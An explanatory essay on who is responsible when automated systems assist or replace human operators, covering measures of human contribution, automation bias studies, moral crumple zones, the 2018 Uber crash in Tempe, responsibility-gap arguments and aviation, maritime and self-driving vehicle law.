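Two hypothetical nurses each call a doctor for 144 of the 160 patients with warnings and for 84 of the other 840. One chooses at random when to depart from the alarm, so she gets help for about 119 of the 200 deteriorating patients and makes about 109 needless calls. The other ignores 16 warnings, all about stable patients, and calls for all 76 deteriorating patients the alarm missed, so she gets help for all 200 and makes 28 needless calls. Both nurses score 0.61. A nurse who always did the opposite of what the alarm indicated would score 0, because anyone who knew the alarm's output could predict her decision.

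*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to the researchers and engineers who try to prevent human error. It argues that they tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their usual solutions would succeed without it. Douer and Meyer's measure has almost the opposite problem, because it counts all unpredictable departures, even careless ones, as contributions.

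The measure also gives little credit for independent agreement. A nurse who carefully examines every patient and reaches the same conclusion as the alarm 99% of the time scores 0.12, the same as a nurse who never looks and departs from the alarm equally often by accident. Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure a person's unique contribution, and that the outcomes would have been much the same without either nurse. That is true while the alarm works. If a sensor fails, the first nurse will probably notice and the second won't, but an average over ordinary nights hardly reflects that difference.

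The formula doesn't include the committee that set the threshold, so the committee's choice counts as part of the machine's share. If the committee lowered the threshold from 7 to 5, the alarm would sound for 32% of patients instead of 16%. A nurse who still followed it 90% of the time would have her score fall from 0.61 to 0.50, even though her behaviour hadn't changed. The committee's choice would also have a large effect on patient care, because the new threshold would catch 49 more deteriorating patients per 1,000.

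Douer and Meyer call their model an initial step. They warn that it assumes the people and machines don't change over time, for example through learning, and that it needs probabilities that may be hard to estimate. They suggest testing how much the score changes under different assumptions, and recalculating it when people's behaviour changes.

They also intend the measure for comparing designs before anyone uses them, so it averages over many future cases. An inquiry couldn't use it to decide how much the nurse contributed on the night the patient's score stayed at 6. An average can also give very little weight to a rare rescue. A nurse who always obeys the alarm except for one patient in 1,000, whom she finds while the alarm is silent, scores about 0.02, even if she saves that patient's life.

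### Do people contribute what the model predicts?

People don't combine information perfectly. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the calculated score with what people did and with what they felt they had contributed. In their first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. They saw rectangles of varying length and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how a computer had classified each rectangle.

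The experimenters made the task harder for half the students by making the two kinds of rectangle more alike. Every student judged 100 items with each of two computer aids, one more accurate than the other. The first 50 with each aid were mainly for practice.

| Student's sensitivity | Aid's sensitivity | Calculated score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
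| 2.3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Students contributed less when the aid was better and more when they were better themselves, as the model predicts. The aid's accuracy had a much larger effect than the students' own. Partial eta squared (the share of variation an influence accounts for once the other influences are set aside) was 0.69 for the aid's accuracy and 0.15 for the students'.

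The poor judges with the good aid contributed almost four times as much as they should have, which made the results worse. Together with the aid, they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability compared with the aid's.

In a second experiment, 30 students with a sensitivity of 1 used two aids with a sensitivity of 2.3. One was set to give errors the same weight as the students did. The other was set to miss almost no defects, so it showed a red light for about 80% of the items, but only half of those were defective. The students' contribution was 0.85 with the second aid and 0.43 with the first (partial eta squared 0.80). The model's predictions were 0.73 and 0.12, respectively. A badly matched threshold can therefore lead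 people to disregard much of the information an accurate machine could provide.

Across the six average scores in the two experiments, the calculated and measured values correlated at 0.98. The model puts the situations in nearly the right order, but it can still be wrong about the amounts. Students contributed over 0.4 in both groups for which the model predicted 0.12. Those groups had the weakest judges and a well-matched, very accurate aid, which is the case that matters most when deciding whether to keep a person in the loop.

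The students also rated their own contribution on a scale of 1 to 7. In the first experiment, poor judges gave themselves 2.5 with the good aid and 4.3 with the poor one. Across the six groups, these ratings correlated at 0.94 with the measured scores, so the students had a fair idea of when they contributed more. But their ratings seemed to depend more on how good they thought the aid was than on their actual contribution. Douer and Meyer suggest regularly showing people the system's accuracy, their own accuracy and their contribution.

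Most of the participants were engineering students, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. A nurse who ignores a warning may not find out for hours whether that was a mistake, and may never know whether the warning was needed if the patient recovers after treatment.

### Following the machine when it is wrong

The students in Tel Aviv relied too little on a good aid. Other experiments have found the opposite error, automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for themselves. They may miss a problem because the machine didn't report it (an omission error) or follow a wrong instruction despite better evidence (a commission error).

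*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight tasks. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that signaled when to respond to the gauges or map. They knew the aid could be wrong and the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

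Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. On average, they thought the aid reported about 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%, so they had not simply overrated it.

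Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. The aid was therefore worth having unless an error on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as bad as an error on one of the other 88. That might well be the case in a real cockpit if the events an aid fails to recognise are also the unusual and dangerous ones.

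The two groups of students may have made opposite errors because their tasks differed. The students in Tel Aviv had nothing else to attend to and learned at once how well they were doing, while Skitka's students had to keep following a target with the joystick. A nurse on a busy ward is usually in a situation closer to that of Skitka's students.

One possible remedy is telling people they will have to answer for their decisions. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested this with two groups in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). In a further experiment (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people have to answer for probably matters. A nurse who only has to explain slow responses has a reason to answer alarms quickly,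 but not to check whether they are right.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* had a similar result with 52 students in a simulated combat task. It compared an aid that was right 60% of the time with one that was right 80% of the time. Students made more identification errors with the less reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

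The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots on airline-style automation, making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Perhaps pilots already expect to answer for how they fly, so the experimenters' instructions added little. If so, reminding hospital nurses that they are accountable would probably do little, because they know that too. Professional training doesn't eliminate automation bias either. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a comparison of Airbus and Boeing that interface design contributes to it even among pilots.

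More recent work on AI advice suggests that reliance can also build up over time. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When a system later gave incorrect guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. The first finding is an association, so it is weaker evidence of a cause than Skitka's comparison of students with and without an aid. But it fits Bainbridge's argument and is a reason to test people after months of use, whereas Skitka's eight simulated flights took little more than an hour in total.

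### The feeling of being in control

People may also feel less in control as automation increases. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions, and events through them, the sense of agency. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied it with a flight simulator and 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in flying. Whenever another aircraft appeared in their path, their own aircraft had to change direction. The experimenters varied how much of this the computer did:

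| Condition | Chooses the new direction | Sets it on the controls | Presses the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least automated | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Fully automated | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the delay between the button press and a message showing whether the conflict was resolved. The actual delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. The estimates indirectly measured agency, because the time between an action and its effect seems shorter to people who acted voluntarily. At the end of each condition, participants also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvres.

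Participants estimated longer delays with each step of automation (partial eta squared 0.69), and their ratings of causing the manoeuvre fell (0.79). Within individual participants, the two measures had an average correlation of −0.84, although each correlation used only four points. The effect on estimated time didn't appear at the shortest delay. The fully automated condition is also hard to compare with the others because participants had no button to press and instead timed the interval from a light and a sound.

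In the other three conditions, the participant pressed the same button, and nothing happened until they did. They still felt less in control when the computer had chosen the direction, and even less when it had also set the controls. Giving someone the last step in a process may therefore do little to make them feel that the result is theirs.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) notes that researchers have proposed this loss of agency as one reason people perform badly when they take over from a failed machine. Berberian and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but they planned to investigate whether systems that give people a stronger sense of control also produce better performance. They hoped their work might lead to guidelines for strengthening that sense.

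Designers would need to be careful with such guidelines, because the participants who felt less in control as the computer did more were right to feel that way. A hospital could probably make nurses feel more in control of an automatic drug pump by adding a button for them to press before each dose. If the nurses had no information of their own about the patient and always pressed the button, they would still score 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure, and they might be less likely to ask for that information.

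## Who is responsible when the operator could not control the outcome?

After an accident with an automated system, people may wrongly blame someone who had little control over what happened, such as the nurse who was handling an emergency while her patient's score stayed at 6. They may also make the opposite mistake and conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed. Philosophers call a harm for which nobody seems responsible a responsibility gap.

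Rules meant to ensure that someone is always responsible can assign responsibility to a person who could not control the outcome. For example, a hospital's rules can make the nurse on duty answerable for an alarm, but this gives her no more control over it.

### Answering for what one may not change

In an authority-responsibility double bind, a person is held responsible for an outcome but lacks the authority to do what they think it requires. This breaks the designers' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority. Whatever the person does, someone can call it an error afterwards.

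In 1993, Hirschhorn described such a case at an American nuclear power plant, where managers required staff to follow every written procedure exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Technicians were at fault if they followed a bad procedure and the job went wrong, but also if they departed from the procedure. They could ask for a change, but this took so long that they quietly did what they thought their boss wanted instead of what he had told them to do.

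Even when a machine only gives advice, people can be held responsible for outcomes they could not control. A nurse will look careless if she ignores a program's warning that turns out to be right, and gullible if she follows one that turns out to be wrong. If she correctly suspects that the program is wrong but can't work out what the patient needs, people may blame her for that too.

In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe how an airline put a captain in a double bind before a crash at Dryden, Ontario, in 1989. His aircraft could carry all the waiting passengers or enough fuel for the whole journey, but not both. He chose to leave some passengers behind. The company overruled him, so he had to refuel at Dryden, where freezing rain began to fall. He couldn't switch off the engines, because the aircraft's auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport had no equipment to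 restart them. But safety rules prohibited de-icing the wings while an engine was running. After several delays, he tried to take off with ice on the wings, and the aircraft crashed.

People first blamed the captain for ignoring an obvious danger. But refusing to take off would have stranded a full aircraft, cost the airline money and perhaps brought him a penalty. The official inquiry took four volumes to explain how the airline, its parent company and the regulator had helped create this dilemma.

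The captain could still have refused. Crashing is much worse than being stranded, and passengers rely on captains to act accordingly even under pressure. The double bind is a good reason to also blame the people who created it, but a weaker reason to excuse him completely. A nurse would have a better excuse if her hospital forbade her to call a doctor unless the alarm had sounded, because she would have no permitted way to help.

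### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator instead protects the technology's reputation, because the public concludes that the nearest operator made a mistake.

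One of her examples is Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the relevant water level directly, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The trouble had started with a clogged pipe that managers had known about for weeks while they kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors rather than the designers' or managers'.

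Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, and the aircraft lost both its autopilot and the protection that normally prevents an Airbus from stalling. One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up. When the wing reached an extreme angle, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew that this type of sensor could ice up and had begun to replace it, but not yet on this aircraft.

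Elish adds that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handover goes wrong, the pilot is then the only part of the system that can have failed under these rules.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer, and many people sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests several reasons why the operators weren't blamed. Investigators had been working for months before the accidents became widely known. The technicians couldn't have known that anything was wrong, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose. The machine had also plainly failed to do what its makers intended, whereas she thinks the systems in her other two cases performed as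 designed.

Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and how newspapers reported them. It shows that a crumple zone can form, but not how often one does or how much blame the operators deserved. As she accepts, the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, although the aircraft's design made that information harder to use.

### What happened in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, reconstructs what the company, the car and the operator did.

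The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's automatic braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Even so, the result suggests that Uber had removed a good deal of protection.

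Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so their system suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act, but it did not signal to her that braking was suppressed. The car would then brake if it could still prevent a collision within Uber's braking limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

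| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
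| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began the one-second delay | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took over | Turned the steering wheel |

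The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had detected her in good time, but each time it changed her classification it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Removing the one-second delay would have done little unless the engineers had also allowed the car to brake more sharply. A rough calculation from the car's recorded speeds gives an impact at under 20 mph if it had braked at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact would still have been at about 35 mph.

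The operator had completed Uber's training, driven the route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance a few months earlier. That night she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet displaying the driving system's information, but its records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

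Uber could have discovered this habit because a camera in the car filmed its operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit testing the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The remaining operator had to watch a machine that seldom required her to act, a job that Fitts and colleagues had warned against in 1951.

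The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency. Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed, according to the agency. The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law bars its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

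The criminal case focused on the operator. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief as saying soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault but that the operator might face charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

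The operator seems to have been only partly a moral crumple zone. Unlike the nurse, who received no warning, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, the NTSB concluded, and she had chosen to watch television. But by the time she looked up, she had about a second to react, and Uber had designed the car to rely on her at that moment. Uber also had more ways to prevent the crash than she did. It could have kept a second operator, watched the recordings, retained the Volvo's braking or tested the system on people crossing in the middle of the road.

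She deserved some blame, but that doesn't reduce the responsibility of Uber's managers and engineers. After the crash, the company took three steps it could have taken beforehand. It put a second operator back in each car, installed a camera that detects inattention in real time, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

### How observers divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people judge a crash when only the driver changes, which newspaper coverage can't show. They used imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine.

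In some versions only one driver made a mistake, for example when the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. Participants put more of the blame on the driver who made the mistake, whether it was a person or a machine. In other versions both drivers were at fault, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. When a person and a machine shared control in these versions, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

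Tempe resembles the second kind of case, so the experiment supports Elish's concern better than her headlines do. It also shows that the effect has a limit, because people were quite willing to blame a machine when its human partner had done nothing wrong, as they had blamed the Therac-25.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in the same circumstances. Participants took the situation's difficulty into account but still blamed the automated cars more. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns how people divide blame within a shared car, because the 2021 study compared a car driving alone with a person driving alone. A manufacturer might therefore attract less blame if it kept a human in the driver's seat, even one who could rarely do anything useful.

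The participants judged short descriptions of imaginary events, without facing victims or sorting through evidence. A jury might reason differently after a trial lasting several weeks. Some people who blame a car may mean the company that made it, while others may only mean that the car caused the death.

### A harm with nobody to blame

In Tempe, an investigator could list the decisions that led to the crash and find the people who made them. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this would become impossible with machines that continue to learn after people start using them. His argument has these steps:

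1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to choose accordingly.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour in response to what it encounters, so its makers and operators can't predict everything it will do.
3. They therefore lack the control that responsibility requires for some of the harm it causes.
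4. Nobody else has that control either.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias did not think society could realistically give up such machines, so he concluded that it would have to face a gap that its traditional ideas about responsibility could not close.

Suppose the ward's alarm learned from each patient's records. Because nurses visit sicker patients more often, it might learn to lower the score of anyone they had not visited recently. This would work on most nights, but during an emergency that brought all the nurses into one room, the alarm would lower the score of every other patient. One of them might die because of a rule that nobody wrote or knew about.

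The argument is valid if "control" means the same thing throughout, but the first two steps seem to need different meanings. If control requires predicting each particular action, the second step is plausible, but the first is doubtful, because people are often responsible for things they could not predict in detail. Someone who throws a bottle off a bridge does not know whom it will hit. If control only requires knowing what kinds of harm may occur, the first step is more plausible, but the second is much harder to establish. Engineers who release a learning alarm know that it may learn something false, although they may not know what.

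Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately kills soldiers who have clearly surrendered. A human soldier who did this could be tried for a war crime. Sparrow considered three parties that might be held responsible for the weapon's act. He thought it unfair to blame the programmers, at least if they had warned of the weapon's limitations, because an autonomous system is meant to make choices they did not determine. He also thought it unfair to blame the commander if the commander's orders had not determined the weapon's choice of target, and he thought nobody could meaningfully punish the machine.

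Sparrow argued that a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. His conclusion is stronger than Matthias's, which leaves open whether people may use machines that create a responsibility gap.

The argument about the commander is the most vulnerable, because armies already expect commanders to answer for subordinates whose decisions they don't control in detail. Sparrow can reply that a soldier who commits a crime is also responsible for it, so the commander does not carry the guilt alone. But this doesn't show that the commander is innocent. If he knew that the weapon might not recognise a surrender and sent it where soldiers were likely to surrender, a court could judge that decision without knowing why the weapon fired.

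### Responsibility for taking the risk

Many critics of the gap start from that decision. The people who build and use a learning machine know that it may do harm in ways they can't predict. If they use it anyway, they are responsible for taking the risk. The committee that set the ward's threshold, for example, could not know which deteriorating patients the alarm would miss, but it knew the alarm would miss some.

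Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that it is unclear when a responsibility gap would occur once people who believe in such gaps accept a plausible restriction on when they can arise. He also rejects two common explanations of why a gap would matter, one based on its bad consequences and the other on Sparrow's requirement for just wars. Some harms might be accidents that followed from a reasonable risk, and societies already live with such accidents.

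*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of machine. On such a view, people can do more after an accident than find someone with full control and blame them. They can also demand an explanation, repair the damage and change how the machine works. This makes a complete absence of responsibility less likely, but a patient's family may still want to know whether anyone did wrong.

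A committee that set the alarm's objective by telling its makers to catch more deteriorating patients would be responsible for the extra needless warnings, because those are a predictable result of what it asked for. It is less clearly responsible for the rule about nurses' visits. The committee did take the risk that the alarm would learn something false, but almost anyone who uses a complicated product, including the nurse, takes a risk as vague as that.

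The reply therefore depends on how specific a person's knowledge of the risk has to be. A reasonable standard is that they must know enough to have a reason to take precautions. The alarm's engineers would probably meet it, since they would know that such programs can learn misleading patterns from records. The committee would meet it if someone had told its members about this risk, or if they had been expected to ask. Setting the objective helps explain why they should have asked, but they are responsible because they decided to use the alarm without finding out.

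### Meaningful human control

Other philosophers accept that gaps can occur and want designers to prevent them. Their main idea is meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and influence a system enough to be responsible for what it does. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, trace the term to the debate over autonomous weapons. They emphasise that people's ability to control a system depends strongly on how others designed the system and its surroundings. They also distinguish effective control from meaningful control. A drug dealer may control his attack dog very effectively, but that is not the kind of control they want to promote.

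Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and appreciates that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

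A system that runs for hours without human intervention could meet both conditions, but an operator who approves every action without understanding any of them would fail the tracing condition.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved presumably wanted it not to hit people, wherever they crossed, but it could not respond properly to a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The tracing condition is harder to assess. The operator knew that she had to prevent collisions, but she got no warning when the car was suppressing its brakes. The engineers who designed that delay understood it, but they relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. Each had part of the understanding that tracing requires, and possibly nobody had all of it.

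On this account, setting an objective can make someone responsible for how a machine pursues it, provided the machine also responds to the reasons behind the objective. The committee wants the alarm to find patients who need help. An alarm that lowers the scores of neglected patients improves its average accuracy but fails to respond to that reason when it matters most. If the alarm did respond to the committee's reasons, and someone understood how, its actions would express what the committee wanted, much as a good assistant's do.

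The two conditions describe a system for which someone would be responsible, but they do not specify whose reasons the system should track if the nurses, the committee and the manufacturer disagree. They are also less useful after an accident involving a system that never met them. An inquiry could conclude that the hospital should not have used such an alarm, which again makes somebody responsible for the decision to use it.

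### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

It may be a mistake to look for one responsible person. When dozens of people contribute to a system, each can blame someone else. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed this "problem of many hands" among the barriers to accountability for computers. One response is to hold the contributors responsible together.

Compensation is easier to share than blame. A court or a contract can divide a sum of money, but one person's guilt doesn't necessarily shrink when another's is discovered. If two engineers both notice the alarm's false rule and decide to keep quiet, each is fully to blame. If twenty people each make a reasonable decision, the combined result may be a disaster for which none of them is guilty. They could still have a joint duty to explain what happened and prevent it from happening again.

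Someone could instead agree beforehand to answer for whatever a machine does. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could do this for autonomous weapons, even if only the agreement connected that person to a particular act. A general who agreed to this would have a strong reason to keep a badly tested weapon out of use.

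The agreement would make the general accountable, but it is harder to see how it could make him guilty. A mother who promises to pay for any window her son breaks owes the money when he breaks one, but she didn't break it herself. If the general had good reason to trust the weapon, blaming him for a killing he could not have foreseen would be largely symbolic.

The proposal needs its requirement of high standing because people with little power also accept responsibility in advance. The operator in Tempe took a job that required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and intervene in emergencies. Uber could have treated that as an agreement to answer for the car, even though she could not restore the second operator or change the braking. The proposal would make it easy to create crumple zones if it did not require that the person who accepts responsibility also be able to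 stop the machine from being used.

Under this proposal, it also doesn't matter who chose the objective. The person who signs could be the one who set it, but could just as well be someone hired to sign. A hospital or an army would need some other reason to ask one rather than the other.

### Does setting the objective include answering for the means?

One such reason is that delegating to a machine differs from delegating to a person. A landlord who asks a builder to repair a roof is usually not to blame if the builder secretly steals the tiles, because the builder made his own choice and can answer for it. A machine can't take over responsibility in this way. On this argument, the person who wanted the result and set the machine to work should keep the responsibility for everything it does to achieve it.

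If people could escape responsibility by choosing machines they didn't understand, a hospital's managers would have an incentive to learn less about its alarm. An objective includes how to weigh possible errors against each other, so a committee that asked only for fewer missed patients, without saying how the alarm should treat patients the nurses had left alone, gave an incomplete instruction.

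The opposing argument is that the chain usually includes someone else. Engineers chose how the alarm would learn, testers decided it was ready, and managers put it on the ward. A tenant who sets the thermostat to 20 has set its objective, but nobody would blame the tenant if a badly installed furnace filled the flat with carbon monoxide. Blaming the committee for a rule it had no way to discover would repeat the injustice of the crumple zone, with doctors and managers in place of the nurse.

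Objectives can also interact in ways that none of the people who set them could control. Flemisch and colleagues recount how automated trading programs, along with other factors, caused a sudden stock market crash on 6 May 2010. The programs traded too fast for people to manage. An investor whose program was selling shares to limit losses might have had an ordinary objective, and the harm might have come from thousands of other programs responding to the same falling prices.

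The tenant's case is more convincing, at least for moral blame. Setting an objective doesn't by itself give a person knowledge of the means or power over them, and it is hard to deserve blame without either. But the argument from delegation does show that whoever gives a machine an objective can't treat it as a colleague who will answer for its own choices. They therefore have a duty to make sure that some person has examined how the machine will pursue the objective and can stop it. The tenant meets this duty by relying on a qualified installer. If the committee never asked whether anyone had tested the alarm on a night when the nurses were all in one room, it would be to blame for that omission, even though the rule that harmed the patient was not its own.

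## Whom do laws and official rules put in command and hold liable?

A judge has to decide whether anyone owes a patient's family money, even if philosophers still disagree about whether a hospital committee deserves blame for a rule its alarm learned by itself. Legislators have to tell hospitals beforehand what they must do. Courts and legislators have settled these matters differently for aircraft, cars, ships, software and weapons. Three questions help in comparing their rules: who may set the machine's task, who is in command while it runs, and who pays compensation or faces punishment if it does harm. Many laws cover only one or two of these questions.

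### The pilot, the driver and the master

US aviation law gives one person, the pilot in command, both authority and accountability, as in military tradition. eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes that pilot "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain this in writing if the regulator asks.

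A rule can put someone in command, but it can't give them the ability to use that authority. Under international rules, the Lion Air captain was the final authority on his flight even while MCAS, a program he had not been told about, pushed the nose down.

The pilot usually doesn't choose the task. The rules for US airlines (GPO, 2014) make the airline responsible for "operational control", which federal regulations define as authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. That is a large part of command, but the same rules put the pilot in command of the aircraft and crew during the flight. Before take-off, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground must both sign a release, and may do so only if both believe the flight will be safe. A captain in a dilemma like the one at Dryden could therefore refuse to sign.

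A regulator can fine a pilot or take away their licence, but a dead passenger's family normally claims compensation from the airline rather than the pilot. On most international flights, the 1999 Montreal Convention obliges the airline to pay up to a set limit even if nobody was at fault.

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Because of rules like this, the HAVEit engineers always let the driver override the machine. Under an amendment in force since 2022, a vehicle meets this requirement while an automated system is driving it, provided that the system meets technical rules and the country has a law on its use. Each country has to decide which person or company is then responsible for the driving.

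A ship's master has long had authority much like an aircraft captain's. The owner decides where the ship should go but, under the main international convention on safety at sea, may not stop the master from making a decision that safety requires. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has tried to preserve this arrangement in its code for autonomous ships. In 2022, a working group of its committees agreed that every such ship should have a human master, however autonomous the ship. The master could be ashore but would need the means to intervene. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in 2032.

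A ship's master ashore depends on a data link. If the link fails in a storm, the master still has authority but cannot use it until the connection returns. Meanwhile, the ship has to follow whatever instructions its designers and owner gave it for that case, so they have made some of the master's decisions in advance.

### When the person in the driver's seat isn't the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for how a self-driving car drives to an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the car's manufacturer or software developer. Every car authorised as self-driving must have such an entity. The government may authorise a car only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road.

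The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the user-in-charge has not committed an offence. This immunity doesn't cover duties such as insuring the car and being fit to take over. It would not have helped the operator in Tempe, because her job was to watch the road.

To hand control back, the car must issue a "transition demand" and keep driving for a set period while the user prepares. The user's immunity ends when that period does, even if they have not touched the wheel. The user could therefore be the only one at fault if a handover goes wrong, which is the problem Elish described for pilots. The Act reduces this risk by requiring the car to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. How well the Act protects users will depend on the length of the period, which the officials who authorise each car will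 help decide.

If the company breaks the conditions of its authorisation, the regulator can fine it, order it to put things right, or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false safety information, is a crime for which managers can go to prison. An Act of 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim first, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to find out what was wrong with the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

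The 2024 Act also sets part of the machine's objective. It requires ministers to publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Few laws on automation come so close to specifying a reference value. But two cars could meet this standard overall while weighing errors differently, for example if one braked hard for every plastic bag and the other occasionally braked too late for a cyclist. The company would still choose between those designs unless the principles became much more detailed.

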